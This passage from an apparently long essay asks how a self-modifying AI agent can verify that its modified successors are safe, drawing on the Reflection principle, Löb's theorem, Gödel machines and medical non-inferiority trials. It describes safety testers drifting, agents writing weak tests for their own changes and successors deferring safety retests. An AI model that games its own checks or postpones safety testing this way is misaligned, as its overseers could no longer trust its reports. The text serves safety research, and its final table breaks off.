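That leaves assessors who haven't taken the drug. The experimenters who disagreed with the soldiers were useful because amphetamine had not affected them. For an agent working alone, the nearest equivalent is a frozen copy of itself from before the modification. Unlike an experimenter, this copy is an earlier version of the subject, and the agent has to decide whether to trust the copy's judgement or its own.

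### When to trust a later opinion

Philosophers have studied this choice in a general form: how much weight should a person give now to an opinion they expect to hold later? Bas van Fraassen proposed an answer in 1984, the principle of *reflection*. Here Cr₀ is a person's present credence, or degree of confidence, and Cr₁ is their later one. The principle requires

Cr₀(*A* | Cr₁(*A*) = *r*) = *r*.

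Given that one's later credence in *A* will be *r*, one's credence in *A* now should be *r*. Someone who is sure they will be 80% confident of rain tomorrow should be 80% confident of it today. If they think they are equally likely to become 90% or 30% confident, they should now be 60% confident, the average. This is sensible when the later opinion comes from learning more, because a person who already knows what the evidence will lead them to believe has no reason to wait before believing it.

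*Distorted Reflection* (Briggs, 2009) recounts a counterexample from the philosopher David Christensen. An imaginary drug called LSQ makes people 99% confident that they can fly by flapping their arms. A person who knows they are about to take LSQ knows they will have this credence, so by the principle they should already be 99% confident that they can fly, which is absurd.

Van Fraassen's original argument for the principle was that a bookmaker could exploit anyone who broke it. Suppose a person thinks there is a 50% chance that they will take LSQ tomorrow, and only a 1% chance that they will be able to fly, whether or not they take it. Today they sell the bookmaker a ticket for 1 cent that pays a dollar if they can fly. The sale is void if they don't take the drug. If they do take it, they will buy the ticket back for 99 cents and lose 98 cents. The bookmaker also offers a side bet, fair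 by the person's own odds, that pays them 49 cents if they take the drug and costs them 49 cents if they don't. Either way, they end up 49 cents poorer.

A guaranteed betting loss usually shows that a person's beliefs contradict each other. Briggs argues that the loss in the drug case shows only self-doubt, meaning that the person expects to reason badly later, and may be right. Someone about to take a drug that will make them believe they can fly could avoid the loss by believing it today, but it would make more sense to give their wallet to a friend first. Van Fraassen (1995) defended the Reflection principle without relying on bets, and noted that most of the critics' examples resembled Ulysses, who foresaw that the sirens' song would disorder his judgement.

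The usual repair is to defer to a later self only if one expects it to be at least as reliable. Philosophers state this condition in different ways. Briggs requires the person to be certain that their later evidence will be true and that they will respond to it as their present standards recommend. Few people could be certain of that, so Briggs also gives a version with a correction:

Cr₀(*A* | Cr₁(*A*) = *r*) = *r* − *D*ᵣ.

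*D*ᵣ is the amount by which the person expects their later credence to exceed what true evidence would support. For LSQ, it is nearly the whole 99%. A modified agent's correction might be smaller. Suppose that whenever the successor is 99% confident that a candidate is safe, its predecessor expects the evidence to support 99% confidence nine times out of ten and only 50% the other time. The average excess is 0.1 × 0.49, or about five percentage points, so the predecessor should be about 94% confident.

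### Where the correction has to come from

Someone has to estimate how often the later judgement will go wrong and by how much, because the formula doesn't provide those numbers. Briggs shows that the formula follows from probability theory alone, so it holds for any drug or modification, however harmful. Knowing nothing about the errors is no reason to assume they cancel out, since an agent keeps only the changes its own tester accepts, and those changes may introduce errors that the tester overlooks.

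The predecessor can make this estimate before it adopts a change, using a faculty that the change has not affected. The successor is in a worse position, because a coherent agent never thinks that its present credence is too high. If it did, it would already have lowered it. A person on LSQ who is 99% confident of being able to fly doesn't think that figure is too high, so they make no correction to it, just as they would make none to their current opinion if they had taken nothing.

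A successor that re-examines the arguments it has accepted will tend to accept them again if it uses the same check. An agent that misses 5% of harmful changes and an agent that misses 50% could both review their decisions and find no mistakes.

The estimate therefore needs many cases whose faults the agent knows about by some other means. In the earlier illustration, the first harmful change raised the tester's miss rate from 5% to 10%. If the agent gave the tester 100 candidates known to be harmful, the tester would accept about five on average at the old rate and ten at the new one. Chance alone typically moves those counts by two or three, so the agent could easily fail to notice the change. With 1,000 such candidates, the expected counts are 50 and 100, and chance typically moves them by only seven to ten.

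Outside information can also directly help an agent whose judgement is impaired. A person on LSQ who believes they can fly might find a note in their own handwriting that says what they took and what it does. If their general reasoning is unimpaired, they may conclude that they can't fly. Whether the note helps depends on which of their faculties still work.

A note might not be enough for the agent that adopted the quicker check, which examines plausible conclusions less strictly. After a long run of successful trials, the agent would find it more plausible that its check still worked than that it had become unreliable. It would therefore examine evidence against the check much more strictly than evidence in its favour, even with no wish to protect itself.

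A successor can also become less reliable while its reasoning stays sound. In another counterexample that Briggs discusses, a person eating spaghetti knows that they will later forget what they ate and remember only that they have spaghetti 10% of the time. Their later credence of 10% that they ate spaghetti at that meal will be reasonable given what they remember, but their present credence is more accurate. An agent that trims its memory to save space could similarly lose the record of a failed trial and reasonably become more confident in the kind of change that failed.

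Keeping records solves that problem only if the agent can trust them. Briggs also describes a traveller who reaches a city by a mountain road and remembers it correctly. If the traveller had come by sea, someone would have replaced their memories with false memories of the mountains, so on arrival they can no longer be sure which way they came. Similarly, if a modification could have rewritten an agent's logs, the agent has some reason to doubt them even when they haven't been changed.

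### When the earlier version is the one that can't see

So far the later self has been at fault, but a modification may also make it the better judge. Spohn (2023), in *A Generalization of the Reflection Principle*, reads van Fraassen's original principle as concerning learning and other favourable changes of opinion. But an agent choosing between two versions of itself still has to determine whether the change was favourable.

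In an example from Briggs, an agnostic is considering a university whose professors think that people may choose what to believe, and expects that studying there would make them believe in God. The agnostic might regard this as a corruption of their standards, in which case the prediction is not evidence about whether God exists. Or they might expect the university to make them sensitive to a kind of evidence they now overlook, in which case they should trust the opinion they will form. They might also expect some of both, and the prediction that they will change their mind is the same in every case.

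A predecessor has the same difficulty when its successor accepts an argument that the predecessor would reject. The successor may have become careless, or it may have seen why the objection fails. Briggs's repair allows for a successor that gathers better evidence and handles it by the old rules, but not for one that has found better rules, because the repair counts every departure from the old rules as an error. A predecessor that followed it strictly would block some improvements.

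When the two versions disagree about a yes-or-no question, exactly one of them is right. If they make errors independently, at rates *e*₀ for the predecessor and *e*₁ for the successor, the chance that the successor is right is

*e*₀(1 − *e*₁) / [*e*₀(1 − *e*₁) + *e*₁(1 − *e*₀)].

Suppose the predecessor is wrong 5% of the time. If the successor is wrong 2% of the time, it is right in about 72% of their disagreements. If the successor is wrong 10% of the time, it is right in about 32%. A disagreement is a reason to follow the successor in the first case and to consider rollback in the second, so the agent again needs to know how reliable the successor is.

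The predecessor can sometimes judge a result it couldn't have produced. If the successor rejects an argument because it has found a case where the premises are true and the conclusion is false, the predecessor can check that case. A report that a cleverer search found no such case is much harder to check. A proof would let the predecessor check some claims of safety too, but a successor that accepts a candidate can usually show only the result of a search.

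### Why agreement can mean so little

If both versions accept a candidate, the agent might think it can be more confident in that candidate. How much more depends on whether the two versions would have made the same mistake. Suppose that 20% of candidates are harmful, that each version wrongly accepts 10% of the harmful ones, and that both always accept the good ones. In the last row of the table, 80% of each version's wrong acceptances come from a shared blind spot, and the rest are independent.

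| What the agent knows | Chance that the candidate is harmful |
|---|---|
| Nothing yet | 20% |
| One version accepts it | 2.4% |
| Both accept it, with independent errors | 0.25% |
| Both accept it, with a shared blind spot | 2.0% |

If the errors are independent, the second acceptance makes harm about ten times less likely. With the shared blind spot, it barely changes the result, and a third or fourth version with the same blind spot would add almost nothing. Two sleep-deprived people who agree that they are fit to drive are in a similar position.

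Successive versions of an agent share most of their faculties, so their agreement is good evidence only about faults in the parts that differ. In the running example, the versions just before and just after the planning change both use the quicker check, so if both accept the argument that the new planning is safe, they may have missed the same flaw. The original version, which still has the slower check, would give a better second opinion on that argument. But if the original version's planning led it to choose too narrow a range of test cases, and the later change didn't fix this, all three versions could wrongly agree that the trial was thorough.

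## Can the earlier version prove that the later one is safe?

An agent might avoid relying on anyone's opinion, including an older copy's, by proving that a change is safe. Drug developers have no complete description of a human body, but an agent can read its own code and weights, which fully determine how it responds to any input. A proof that a program never does something also holds for every input, including those nobody thought to test, whereas three hundred thousand clean runs show only that a harm is rare.

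### The Gödel machine

Schmidhuber (2003), in *Gödel Machines*, designed an agent that works this way. Its starting program has one part that deals with the world by any ordinary method, and another part that searches for proofs. The machine can rewrite any of its code, including the proof searcher, but only after it proves a *target theorem*:

*u*(switch at time *t*) > *u*(do not switch at time *t*).

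Here *u* is the machine's utility, typically the total reward it expects over the rest of its life. The theorem includes a time because checking and switching take a while, and the machine drops the plan if that time has already passed.

If a Gödel machine doesn't switch to a rewrite, its old program keeps searching and may find a better one later. The proof therefore has to show that adopting the rewrite now is better than waiting for another. It also has to account for any changes the successor will later make to itself. In the running example, the agent's quicker check let through a harmful change to its planning. A Gödel machine would have to count that later damage against the quicker check before adopting it.

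Every proof starts from axioms, which the machine assumes. Schmidhuber's axioms cover the hardware, the initial program, the rewards and costs, the utility function and the ways the environment may respond. The environment axioms can be vague, specifying only that the environment follows one of a given set of probability distributions. The machine can extend a proof only by fixed rules, so it never makes an invalid step, but its axioms can be wrong. If the machine assumes that its memory never fails, but a memory chip occasionally does, it can correctly prove that a rewrite is safe and then run something different from what it proved safe.

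To approve the quicker check, the agent would need an axiom about how often it will meet unsound arguments for plausible conclusions. Its code doesn't contain that rate, so the agent would have to estimate it from experience, and the proof would be no more reliable than the estimate. Hibbard (2014) makes the same objection to all such proofs about the environment in *Ethical Artificial Intelligence*. The proof depends just as much on the utility function, because an agent rewarded only for speed can prove that a careless check is an improvement.

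A Gödel machine also ignores any change that it can't prove is an improvement. Some proofs might be easy. Schmidhuber's example is a rewrite that doubles the speed of part of the proof search, which would almost certainly save more time than the moment it takes to install. It is much harder to prove that a change to a neural network's weights is an improvement, because "judges arguments better" has no agreed formal definition. *Safety Must Survive Self-Improvement* (2026) notes that where such proofs are unavailable, practical systems rely on running programs and observing the results. The Darwin Gödel Machine and the Huxley-Gödel Machine both work this way.

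### Trusting a successor without predicting it

Even with perfect axioms, the agent couldn't prove a smarter candidate safe by checking each action it would take. If the agent could predict those actions in detail, it would already be as smart as the candidate. Fallenstein and Soares (2015) call this the Vingean principle in *Vingean Reflection*. Similarly, the programmer of a strong chess engine has good reason to expect it to win but doesn't know which moves it will make.

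The predecessor therefore needs a general argument that doesn't depend on predicting individual actions. Suppose the candidate will act only when it has proved that the action is safe. The predecessor could then reason that whatever the candidate proves is true, so whatever it does will be safe. But if the candidate uses the same proof system as the predecessor, the predecessor can't prove that whatever the candidate proves is true.

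### Löb's theorem

Write □*P* for "*P* is provable in this system". The system trusts itself about *P* if it can prove □*P* → *P*, meaning that if it can prove *P*, then *P* is true. In 1955, the logician Martin Löb showed that this apparently modest claim is rarely available. As Demski and Garrabrant (2019) explain in *Embedded Agency*, if a system can prove that a proof of *P* would imply the truth of *P*, then it can prove *P*. In symbols,

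□(□*P* → *P*) → □*P*.

This holds for any standard system that includes ordinary arithmetic. The argument uses a self-referential sentence *L*: "If *L* is provable, then *P*." Suppose the system can prove □*P* → *P*.

1. If *L* is provable, then the system can prove "if *L* is provable, then *P*". It can also prove that *L* is provable, by checking the proof. Together these give a proof of *P*. So □*L* → □*P*.
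2. By assumption, □*P* → *P*. So □*L* → *P*.
3. That is exactly what *L* says, so the system has now proved *L*.
4. Since *L* is provable, step 2 gives *P*.

The argument works whether or not *P* is true, so a system that trusts itself about a false statement, by proving □*P* → *P*, can also prove that statement. *Formalizing the presumption of independence* (2022) concludes that a proof system can trust itself about a statement only if it can already prove it. If *P* is 0 = 1, then □*P* → *P* means that the system is consistent, or never proves a contradiction. So no consistent system of this kind can prove its own consistency, which is Gödel's second incompleteness theorem.

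Now let *P* be "action *a* is safe". To use its general argument, the predecessor must prove

□Safe(*a*) → Safe(*a*)

for every action *a*. By Löb's theorem, it could then prove that every action is safe, including deleting its only backup. A predecessor that proves only truths therefore can't approve the candidate this way, even if the candidate would never do any harm. Yudkowsky and Herreshoff (2013), in *Tiling Agents for Self-Modifying AI*, call this the *Löbian obstacle*. It arises even if the candidate is an exact copy, with no new faults at all.

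This obstacle appears when the candidate's safety depends on the truth of whatever it goes on to prove. Programmers often prove things about software without meeting it. A sorting program, for example, doesn't act on proofs, so whether it sorts correctly doesn't depend on their truth. Similarly, the predecessor might prove that a faster candidate always reaches the same verdicts as the predecessor does, since that doesn't require showing that the verdicts are right.

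Löb's theorem can also lead an agent to a bad choice through valid proofs. Demski and Garrabrant imagine an agent that can take either $5 or $10. It searches for proofs of what each choice would give, takes the $5 if it finds a proof that the $5 gives more, and otherwise takes the $10. Let *P* be "if I take the $5, I get $5, and if I take the $10, I get nothing". If *P* were provable, the agent would find the proof and take the $5. Both halves of *P* would then be true, the second because logic counts an "if" statement as true when its condition is false. So a proof of *P* would make *P* true. The agent's proof system can prove this, so by Löb's theorem it can prove *P*, and with enough time to search the agent takes the $5. An agent that used this method to decide whether to adopt a candidate could make the same mistake.

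### A chain of weaker systems

A system can't prove that everything it proves is true, but a stronger system can. Let *T*₀ be ordinary arithmetic together with true axioms about the agent. Let *T*₁ be *T*₀ plus the assumption that whatever *T*₀ proves is true. *T*₂ adds the same assumption about *T*₁, and *T*₃ adds it about *T*₂. An agent that starts with *T*₃ can approve a series of successors, as long as each uses a weaker system than the one before.

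| Generation | Proof system | Successors it can approve by the general argument |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | *T*₃ | Those using *T*₂ or weaker |
| 2 | *T*₂ | Those using *T*₁ or weaker |
| 3 | *T*₁ | Those using *T*₀ or weaker |
| 4 | *T*₀ | Only those that give up part of *T*₀ |

Suppose the first agent finds a better way to plan. It builds this into a candidate that uses *T*₂ and approves the candidate because *T*₃ includes the assumption that whatever *T*₂ proves is true. The second agent improves its memory and moves to *T*₁, and the third speeds up its search and moves to *T*₀. The fourth agent may discover the best improvement of all, but it can approve a successor only if that successor gives up some of ordinary arithmetic.

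The loss of proving power might hardly matter at first, because many facts about programs can be proved with only basic arithmetic. The larger problem is that each approval by this method uses up a level, however small the improvement. An agent that started with *T*₁₀₀ could approve 100 changes before it reached *T*₀, which would take a little over three months at one change a day. Rolling back to an earlier version would restore the stronger system, but the agent would lose the improvements made since.

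Yudkowsky and Herreshoff constructed two infinite sequences of agents in which each agent can justify starting the next and none falls below a chosen level of proving power. One construction uses a number κ that decreases by one with each generation. A reader's comment on *Tiling agents with transfinite parametric polymorphism* reported a worry that such a sequence is still effectively finite, because some agent would discover that κ had run out. The reply was that the agents never discover anything about κ, so each can approve another.

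### Permission to act without proof of truth

Weaver (2013), in *Paradoxes of Rational Agency and Formal Systems That Verify Their Own Soundness*, starts with an easier case, an assistant that proves theorems but never acts. Suppose an agent may take some action once it has verified *A*, and its assistant reports a proof of *A* in the system they share. The agent still can't infer from this report that *A* is true. It has to check the proof line by line, although it already knows the proof will pass.

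Letting the agent act on "*A* is provable" as well as on *A* doesn't cover every case. An agent might know that *A*(*n*) is provable for each number *n*, yet be unable to prove that *A*(*n*) holds for all of them. Weaver therefore adds *assertibility*. A statement is assertible if it has a perfect rational justification. In Weaver's system, *A* implies that *A* is assertible, but the reverse is not an axiom. The system can then prove that everything it proves is assertible, and that its own consistency is assertible. Designers let the agent act on "*A* is assertible" wherever it could have acted on *A*.

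This avoids the obstacle because the designers' rule lets the agent act on the assertibility of *A* without inferring *A* itself, though the agent has no proof that the rule is wise. Weaver shows that if the underlying axioms are true, the system never proves a false statement of arithmetic to be assertible. Consistency alone doesn't guarantee this. For example, adding to arithmetic the false axiom that arithmetic is inconsistent produces a system that never contradicts itself but can prove that 0 = 1 is assertible. This distinction also matters for the Gödel machine, because Schmidhuber's optimality theorem assumes only that the axioms are consistent. A machine with consistent but false axioms could prove that a harmful rewrite is beneficial.

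A successor that acts is harder to approve, since the predecessor has to accept all its future judgements at once. Weaver's solution gives each agent in the chain a slightly different licence. Agent *i* may act if it can prove that the action makes its goal assertible κᵢ times over, as in "it is assertible that it is assertible that the goal is achieved". Each κ is one larger than the next:

κ₁ = κ₂ + 1, κ₂ = κ₃ + 1, and so on forever.

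Ordinary whole numbers cannot keep decreasing like this, so the κs have no definite values. However, any finite part of the list can be satisfied, so the equations never produce a contradiction. The extra layer in each agent's licence allows it to approve the next agent. Weaver suggests thinking of κ₁ as some very large unspecified number, admits that the approach is nonstandard, and doubts that the problem has a standard solution as stated. Under this approach, an agent no longer proves that its goal will be achieved, only that the goal is assertible some indefinite number of times over.

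### The procrastination paradox

Even if an agent could fully trust its successors' proofs, the results could be bad. Suppose it must press a button, and any day will do. Each day's version can press the button or leave it to the next version, but may do either only if it has proved that the button will eventually be pressed. Today's version reasons that tomorrow's will act only on such a proof, and that the proof will be correct, so it concludes that it can safely leave the button for tomorrow. Every later version reasons the same way, so none of them presses the button, although each has proved that one of them will.

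This is the *procrastination paradox*. A system that allowed this reasoning would prove something false, so full trust, which seemed desirable, would make its proofs unreliable. The chain from *T*₃ to *T*₀ avoids this problem if it stops at *T*₀, because the last version can't justify waiting and has to press the button itself. Weaver's chain has no last version, and its licences appear to let every agent hand the job to the next.

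Each version of a self-modifying agent might leave a thorough safety retest to its successor, reasoning that the successor would postpone it again only if that were safe.

### Self-trust with probabilities

An agent that assigns probabilities may not need proof of its own soundness. Demski, Hsia and Rapoport (2025), in *Understanding Trust*, credit Stuart Armstrong with observing that Löb's theorem does not hold for probabilistic reasoning. They show that, under certain assumptions, an agent that chooses actions by expected value never strictly prefers to modify itself. One assumption is that the agent knows or overestimates how good its later choice will be, even if it doesn't know what it will choose. They compare this to knowing how good your next chess move will be before you know what it is, and call the assumption rather strong. They also restrict each self-modification to changing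 one response to one observation.

Their theorem is about stability and doesn't show that an agent is safe, since one with bad goals or poor judgement could equally prefer to stay as it is. They also point out that an agent can't learn from experience how good a permanent change to itself is, because it never finishes observing the consequences.

An agent needs many facts that it could work out but hasn't had time to. *Logical induction*, which Garrabrant and colleagues introduced in 2016, assigns probabilities to mathematical statements before anyone has proved or disproved them. The probabilities behave like prices in a market, and the standard is that no trader with limited computing power should be able to make unlimited profits while risking only a limited amount. The standard can't rule out all profit, because a trader with enough computing power could always exploit an agent that hadn't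 finished its calculations.

In the long run, a logical inductor comes to trust its own later beliefs, roughly in line with van Fraassen's Reflection principle. This trust doesn't require a proof that those beliefs will be right, so Löb's theorem doesn't prevent it.

This guarantee doesn't specify when the trust becomes justified, and Demski and colleagues warn that the early probabilities can be almost anything. It also applies only to a single procedure that keeps running. If an agent replaces the procedure, its trust in what the old one would have concluded with more time is little evidence about the new one. *Formalizing the presumption of independence* suggests that estimators that weigh arguments without treating them as proofs might also be able to trust themselves, since they can revise an estimate when a better argument appears.

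*Löb-Safe Logics for Reflective Agents* (2024) avoids the obstacle by modelling agents that are confident in particular beliefs for which they have strong evidence, but have no general confidence in their beliefs. Such an agent still couldn't give a general reason to trust its successor.

### Proving less

The obstacle matters less if the predecessor tries to prove weaker claims. In the running example, it could prove that the quicker check always stops within its time limit, that the check never accepts a step after finding a counterexample, and that the planning code can't alter the check. None of these claims requires the check's verdicts to be true. The agent could likewise prove that a proof checker accepts only proofs that follow certain rules, without proving that the rules lead only to truths.

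There is a separate reason to settle for less. *The Self-Improvement Problem* (2026) proves that no program that always reaches a verdict can accept every improvement and reject everything else. A candidate could contain a copy of the tester, compute the verdict on itself, and then perform badly if accepted and well if rejected, so the tester would be wrong either way. A tester with a limited number of candidates and a time limit for evaluating each one can check them all, but its guarantee then covers only the score it can calculate within that limit. *The Unverifiability of Artificial General Intelligence (AGI) Alignment, Static and Dynamic* (2026) adds that a verifier may exist for any single fixed version, and that its undecidability results for changing systems concern the step from one version to the next. This favours proving things about a part that stays fixed.

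*Verification and Self-Improvement in Agentic AI* (Lu, 2026) gives a small example of such a proof. The task was to repair programs that take eight inputs, each 0 or 1, and combine them in pairs through AND, OR and XOR gates until one output remains. Every gate began as AND, and the repair agent could change only the gates it had permission to edit. A fixed checker tested each proposed program on all 256 possible combinations of inputs.

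Under the old permissions, the gate that produced the final output had to remain AND. Lu considers a target function that outputs 1 if the first four inputs are all 1 or the last four are all 1. When the first four inputs are 1 and the last four are 0, the correct output is 1. But AND, OR and XOR all turn two 0s into a 0, so the half of the program that reads the last four inputs produces 0, and so does the final AND gate. No program allowed by the old permissions can therefore match the target.

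A predecessor could prove a limit like this about a much smarter successor without predicting anything it will do. The limit holds only while the successor can't change the permissions, so something other than the successor has to enforce them. The computation needed for Lu's exhaustive checking also grows quickly with the number of inputs. With 40 inputs instead of eight, the checker would have to test more than a trillion combinations.

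Lu also compared a repair agent that tried programs in order with one that used the checker's counterexamples to skip programs that couldn't be right. With permission to edit every gate, both could eventually solve the same 2,187 tasks, but the first called the checker 1,094 times on average and the second about ten times. The better search made a large practical difference without making any new task solvable. Conversely, a proof that an update makes new tasks solvable doesn't show that the agent will perform better in use. Lu requires separate evidence of better performance, such as fresh tests comparing both versions, with an allowance for differences between the tests and real work.

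Repeating a check can make up for some unreliability. If a checker with random errors is right at least two-thirds of the time on every case, Lu's bound implies that a majority vote of 83 independent runs is wrong less than 1% of the time. Repeated calls to an AI judge with the same blind spot are not independent, so the bound doesn't apply to them.

If an agent can't define a harm precisely enough to prove it absent, it has to rely on testing. Even a low miss rate may not be good enough if it never improves. *Information-Theoretic Limits of Safety Verification for Self-Improving Systems* (2026) requires that the chances of accepting a harmful change at each step add up to a finite total over all future steps, while useful changes still get through. The tester would therefore have to keep getting more accurate for as long as the agent kept changing. If the chance stays at 1% per step, the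 total grows without limit, but if it is 1% at the first step, a quarter of that at the second, a ninth at the third and so on, the total never exceeds about 1.65%.

Someone also has to choose which properties to prove. In *Self-Authored Verification Is Unreliable in Heuristic Self-Improving Agents* (2026), agents wrote the tests for their own improvements. Weaker agents often overwrote useful strategies while still passing easy tests. Stronger agents were more stable, but still misjudged how they would perform when conditions changed. Proofs could have the same problem if each successor chose what to prove about itself. A successor might replace "this check finds unsound arguments" with "this check always finishes on time", and every later version could prove that without error.

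## What is a modified agent compared with when nothing stays fixed?

When an agent can't prove that a change is safe, it has to run the modified version and compare the results with a baseline. A drug trial compares two groups of people whose bodies work in much the same way, and human biology stays the same for the next trial. A self-modifying agent can adopt a change after each trial, so by its twentieth it may differ in nineteen ways from the agent that ran the first.

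### What shared biology provides

Shared biology keeps the comparator stable. Patients who take a placebo or an established drug this year respond much as similar patients did last year. Shared biology also lets researchers apply findings to other people and other drugs. A trial with 3,000 patients can guide the treatment of millions, and doctors who know that one drug damages the kidneys watch for the same damage with related drugs.

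Findings from one copy of an agent apply to other copies of the same version better than findings from one patient apply to another, because the copies are identical. They apply less well to other versions of the agent. Suppose a sound trial shows that the agent can safely cut its search for flaws to one second when a conclusion looks plausible. If the agent later changes how it estimates plausibility, the new version may apply the short search to arguments that the tested version would have examined at length.

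Doctors have a similar problem when patients take several drugs. Sildenafil (Viagra) and the nitrates used for angina both lower blood pressure, and a patient who can safely take either may collapse after taking both. Changes to an agent can also be harmless alone and harmful together. Suppose the quicker check lets some bad arguments through, but the agent catches most of them later by rereading its stored working. A second change saves memory by deleting the working for every argument the agent accepts. This would do little harm with the old check, which let few bad arguments through. With both changes, the agent accepts more bad arguments and no longer has the working it needs to catch them.

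Twenty changes make 190 pairs and over a million possible combinations. The agent doesn't have to test them all, because it runs only one combination at a time and Phase 3 tests the whole candidate. But if it tests two changes separately and then adopts both, no trial has covered the combination. The same is true if it finds that the fifth of its twenty changes was harmful and removes only that one. Rolling back to the frozen copy from before the fifth change would restore a tested version, but it would also lose the fifteen later changes.

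### Medicine's baseline also moves

If a disease already has a good treatment, giving patients a placebo may be unethical. Researchers then compare the new drug with the established one and rely on older trials to show that the established drug beats a placebo. They assume that the established drug's advantage over placebo is as large now as it was in those trials, which statisticians call the constancy assumption. Julious (2011), in *The ABC of non-inferiority margin setting*, warns that this advantage can shrink over the years, a problem known as "placebo creep".

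The response to a placebo also varies between groups of patients. *A victim of its own progress* (Lev, Borovoi and colleagues, 2026) reports that in trials of drugs to prevent migraine, about 21% of patients on a placebo improved by at least half. The placebo response was stronger in North America, and among patients who had never taken a preventive drug. The same drug could therefore beat a placebo by different amounts in different trials.

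Researchers can deal with this by including a placebo group in the new trial, where that is ethical, and remeasuring the baseline. An agent could do the same by rerunning its original version.

### How "not worse" becomes worse

A new drug that works no better than the old one may still be worth having if it is safer, cheaper or easier to take. Researchers can test such a drug in a *non-inferiority trial*. Before the trial, they choose a *non-inferiority margin*, the largest loss of effectiveness they will accept, and the drug passes if the results rule out a larger loss. If the old drug cures 90% of patients and the margin is 10 percentage points, the results must show with high confidence that the new drug cures more than 80%.

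*Non-adherence in non-inferiority trials* (Mo, Lim and colleagues, 2020) describes the margin as the effectiveness that people are willing to give up for the drug's other benefits. It adds that researchers sometimes choose the margin for practical reasons, since a trial with a wider margin needs fewer patients. The quicker check is a good candidate for a non-inferiority trial, because the agent wants it for its speed and might accept slightly worse verdicts.

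A series of such trials can lead to bio-creep. Drug B passes against drug A, and drug C passes against drug B. Each loss is within the margin, but nobody has shown that C is close enough to A. Lev and colleagues recommend anchoring the margin to the original drug's results against a placebo, so that small losses can't add up unnoticed.

Gladstone and Vach (2014), in *Choice of Non-Inferiority (NI) Margins Does Not Protect against Degradation*, estimated how often a treatment that passes a non-inferiority trial is worse than the old one. They collected 174 trials and simulated each one 10,000 times, keeping its margin and sample size but drawing the new treatment's true effect at random. In their moderate scenario, 69% of all the simulated treatments were worse than the old ones. For the median trial, 56% of the treatments that passed were worse. Widening or narrowing the assumed spread of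 effects moved this median between 49% and 62%.

The result depends heavily on how many bad treatments enter the trials. Gladstone and Vach concede that their optimistic scenario may be more realistic. In that scenario, only half of the treatments entering trials are worse, and an average of 36% of those that pass are worse. Beryl and Vach (2011), in *Is there a danger of "biocreep" with non-inferiority trials?*, found that new treatments in registered trials did slightly better than the old ones on average, and concluded that a general decline was not imminent. Bio-creep is therefore a risk in medicine, but not an established trend. The risk might be greater for an agent, because proposing a change takes far less work than developing a drug, so the agent has less reason to discard poor changes before testing.

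Careless testing tends to hide differences between treatments, which makes a drug more likely to fail a trial meant to show that it is better, but more likely to pass a non-inferiority trial. Schumi and Wittes point out that a non-inferiority trial has no internal check on whether it could have detected a difference. Mo and colleagues describe a simulation of four successive trials in which the treatments were 10%, 20%, 30% and 40% less effective than the original. When all patients took the treatment assigned to them, the first treatment had a 2% chance of acceptance. When 30% of each group switched to the other group's treatment, even the fourth had a 7% chance.

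An agent could make a similar mistake by choosing test arguments that rarely have plausible conclusions. The quicker check would then seldom shorten its search, so the trial would rarely expose its main weakness. The agent could guard against this by running the same trial on a deliberately damaged copy. If the damaged copy passes, the trial is too weak to show that the real candidate is safe.

### Three choices of comparator

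Suppose an agent judges 90% of arguments correctly. It adopts 20 changes, each with a non-inferiority margin of 2 percentage points, and its tests are always correct.

If an agent compares each candidate with its latest version, its score may drop by 0.02 with every change. After 20 such changes, the score could fall from 0.90 to 0.50, no better than tossing a coin.

If the agent always compares candidates with the original version, its score can never fall below 0.88. But if the first ten changes raise the score to 0.97, a candidate that scores 0.88 would still pass, so the agent could lose all of its gains in one step.

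The agent can prevent both problems by comparing each candidate with every version it has approved. A candidate then has to be within 0.02 of the best of them. Once the agent has reached 0.97, it can't fall below 0.95.

| Comparator | Lowest possible score after 20 changes with no gains | Lowest possible score after ten changes that reach 0.97 and ten more |
|---|---|---|
| Latest version | 0.50 | 0.77 |
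| Original version | 0.88 | 0.88 |
| Every approved version | 0.88 | 0.95 |

If tests were perfect and gave a single score, the agent would only need to compare candidates with its best version. But real scores depend partly on luck, so the agent doesn't know for certain which version is best. There may also be no single best version. For example, one version might catch more unsound arguments while another rejects fewer sound ones.

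Another option is to keep the latest version as the comparator but use a smaller margin. If the agent splits a total allowed loss of 0.02 equally among 20 changes, each gets a margin of 0.001. A margin 20 times smaller needs 400 times as many test cases, because the number grows with the inverse square of the margin. Suppose two equally good versions disagree on 5% of arguments. With a margin of 0.02, about 770 arguments give the candidate an 80% chance of passing a test at the usual 5% error level. With a margin of 0.001, the same chance takes about 309,000. An agent might run that many in an afternoon, but it would also need the right answers to the 15,000 or so on which the versions disagreed.

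The agent could also require every candidate to be better than the latest version. With perfect tests, its score could then never decline. But it would have to reject the quicker check unless speed also counted toward the score.

### Why repeated tests need an error budget

Real tests make mistakes, and these accumulate even with the right comparator. A test at the 5% level wrongly passes a barely unacceptable change 5% of the time. If an agent tests 20 such changes independently, the chance that it approves at least one is

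1 − 0.95²⁰ ≈ 0.64.

To keep the overall chance at 5%, the agent can treat that 5% as an *error budget* and divide it among the tests, so that each of the 20 tests gets 0.25%. An agent that never stops changing can't divide its budget equally, but it can assign half to the first test, a sixth to the second, a twelfth to the third, and 1/[*t*(*t* + 1)] to test number *t*. These shares never add up to more than the whole budget. But the hundredth test gets less than a ten-thousandth of it, so a change that would have passed easily at the start may need far stronger evidence by then.

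### Updates to medical software

Regulators have already faced this problem in medical software that learns from patients' data. *Diachronic and synchronic variation in the performance of adaptive machine learning systems* notes that medical regulation was designed for products that do not evolve, such as drugs. In 2019, the FDA proposed letting manufacturers make some changes under a plan it had approved in advance. *Approval policies for modifications to Machine Learning-Based Software as a Medical Device* (Feng, Emerson and Simon, 2019) uses simulations to study rules for approving updates under such a plan.

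The simulated software judged whether patients had a disease. *Sensitivity* is the share of sick patients it detects, and *specificity* is the share of healthy patients it correctly identifies as healthy. An update was acceptable if it improved at least one of these and worsened neither by more than 0.05. Simple policies compared each update with either the latest version or the original, testing at the 5% significance level. Two other policies compared it with every version approved so far and used an error budget.

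One of these budgeted policies limited the expected number of bad approvals to 0.2 in any window of 15 steps. Each test used part of the budget, which became available again once the test left the window. Feng and colleagues chose a limited window because a budget that never refilled would eventually leave too little for any useful test. The guarantee is therefore weaker than a lifetime limit, and over 200 steps it would allow between two and three bad approvals on average. The other policy gained budget whenever it found a version clearly better than the previous benchmark.

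Feng and colleagues provoked bio-creep by making each proposed update 0.025 worse on one measure and 0.0125 better on the other, swapping the two measures each time. Each update was acceptable compared with the version before it, but any two in a row made both measures worse. The table gives averages over 50 runs of 200 steps, and its last row shows the policy that limits bad approvals.

| Policy | Versions approved, including the original | Final sensitivity | Final specificity |
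|---|---|---|---|
| Never update | 1.0 | 0.788 | 0.787 |
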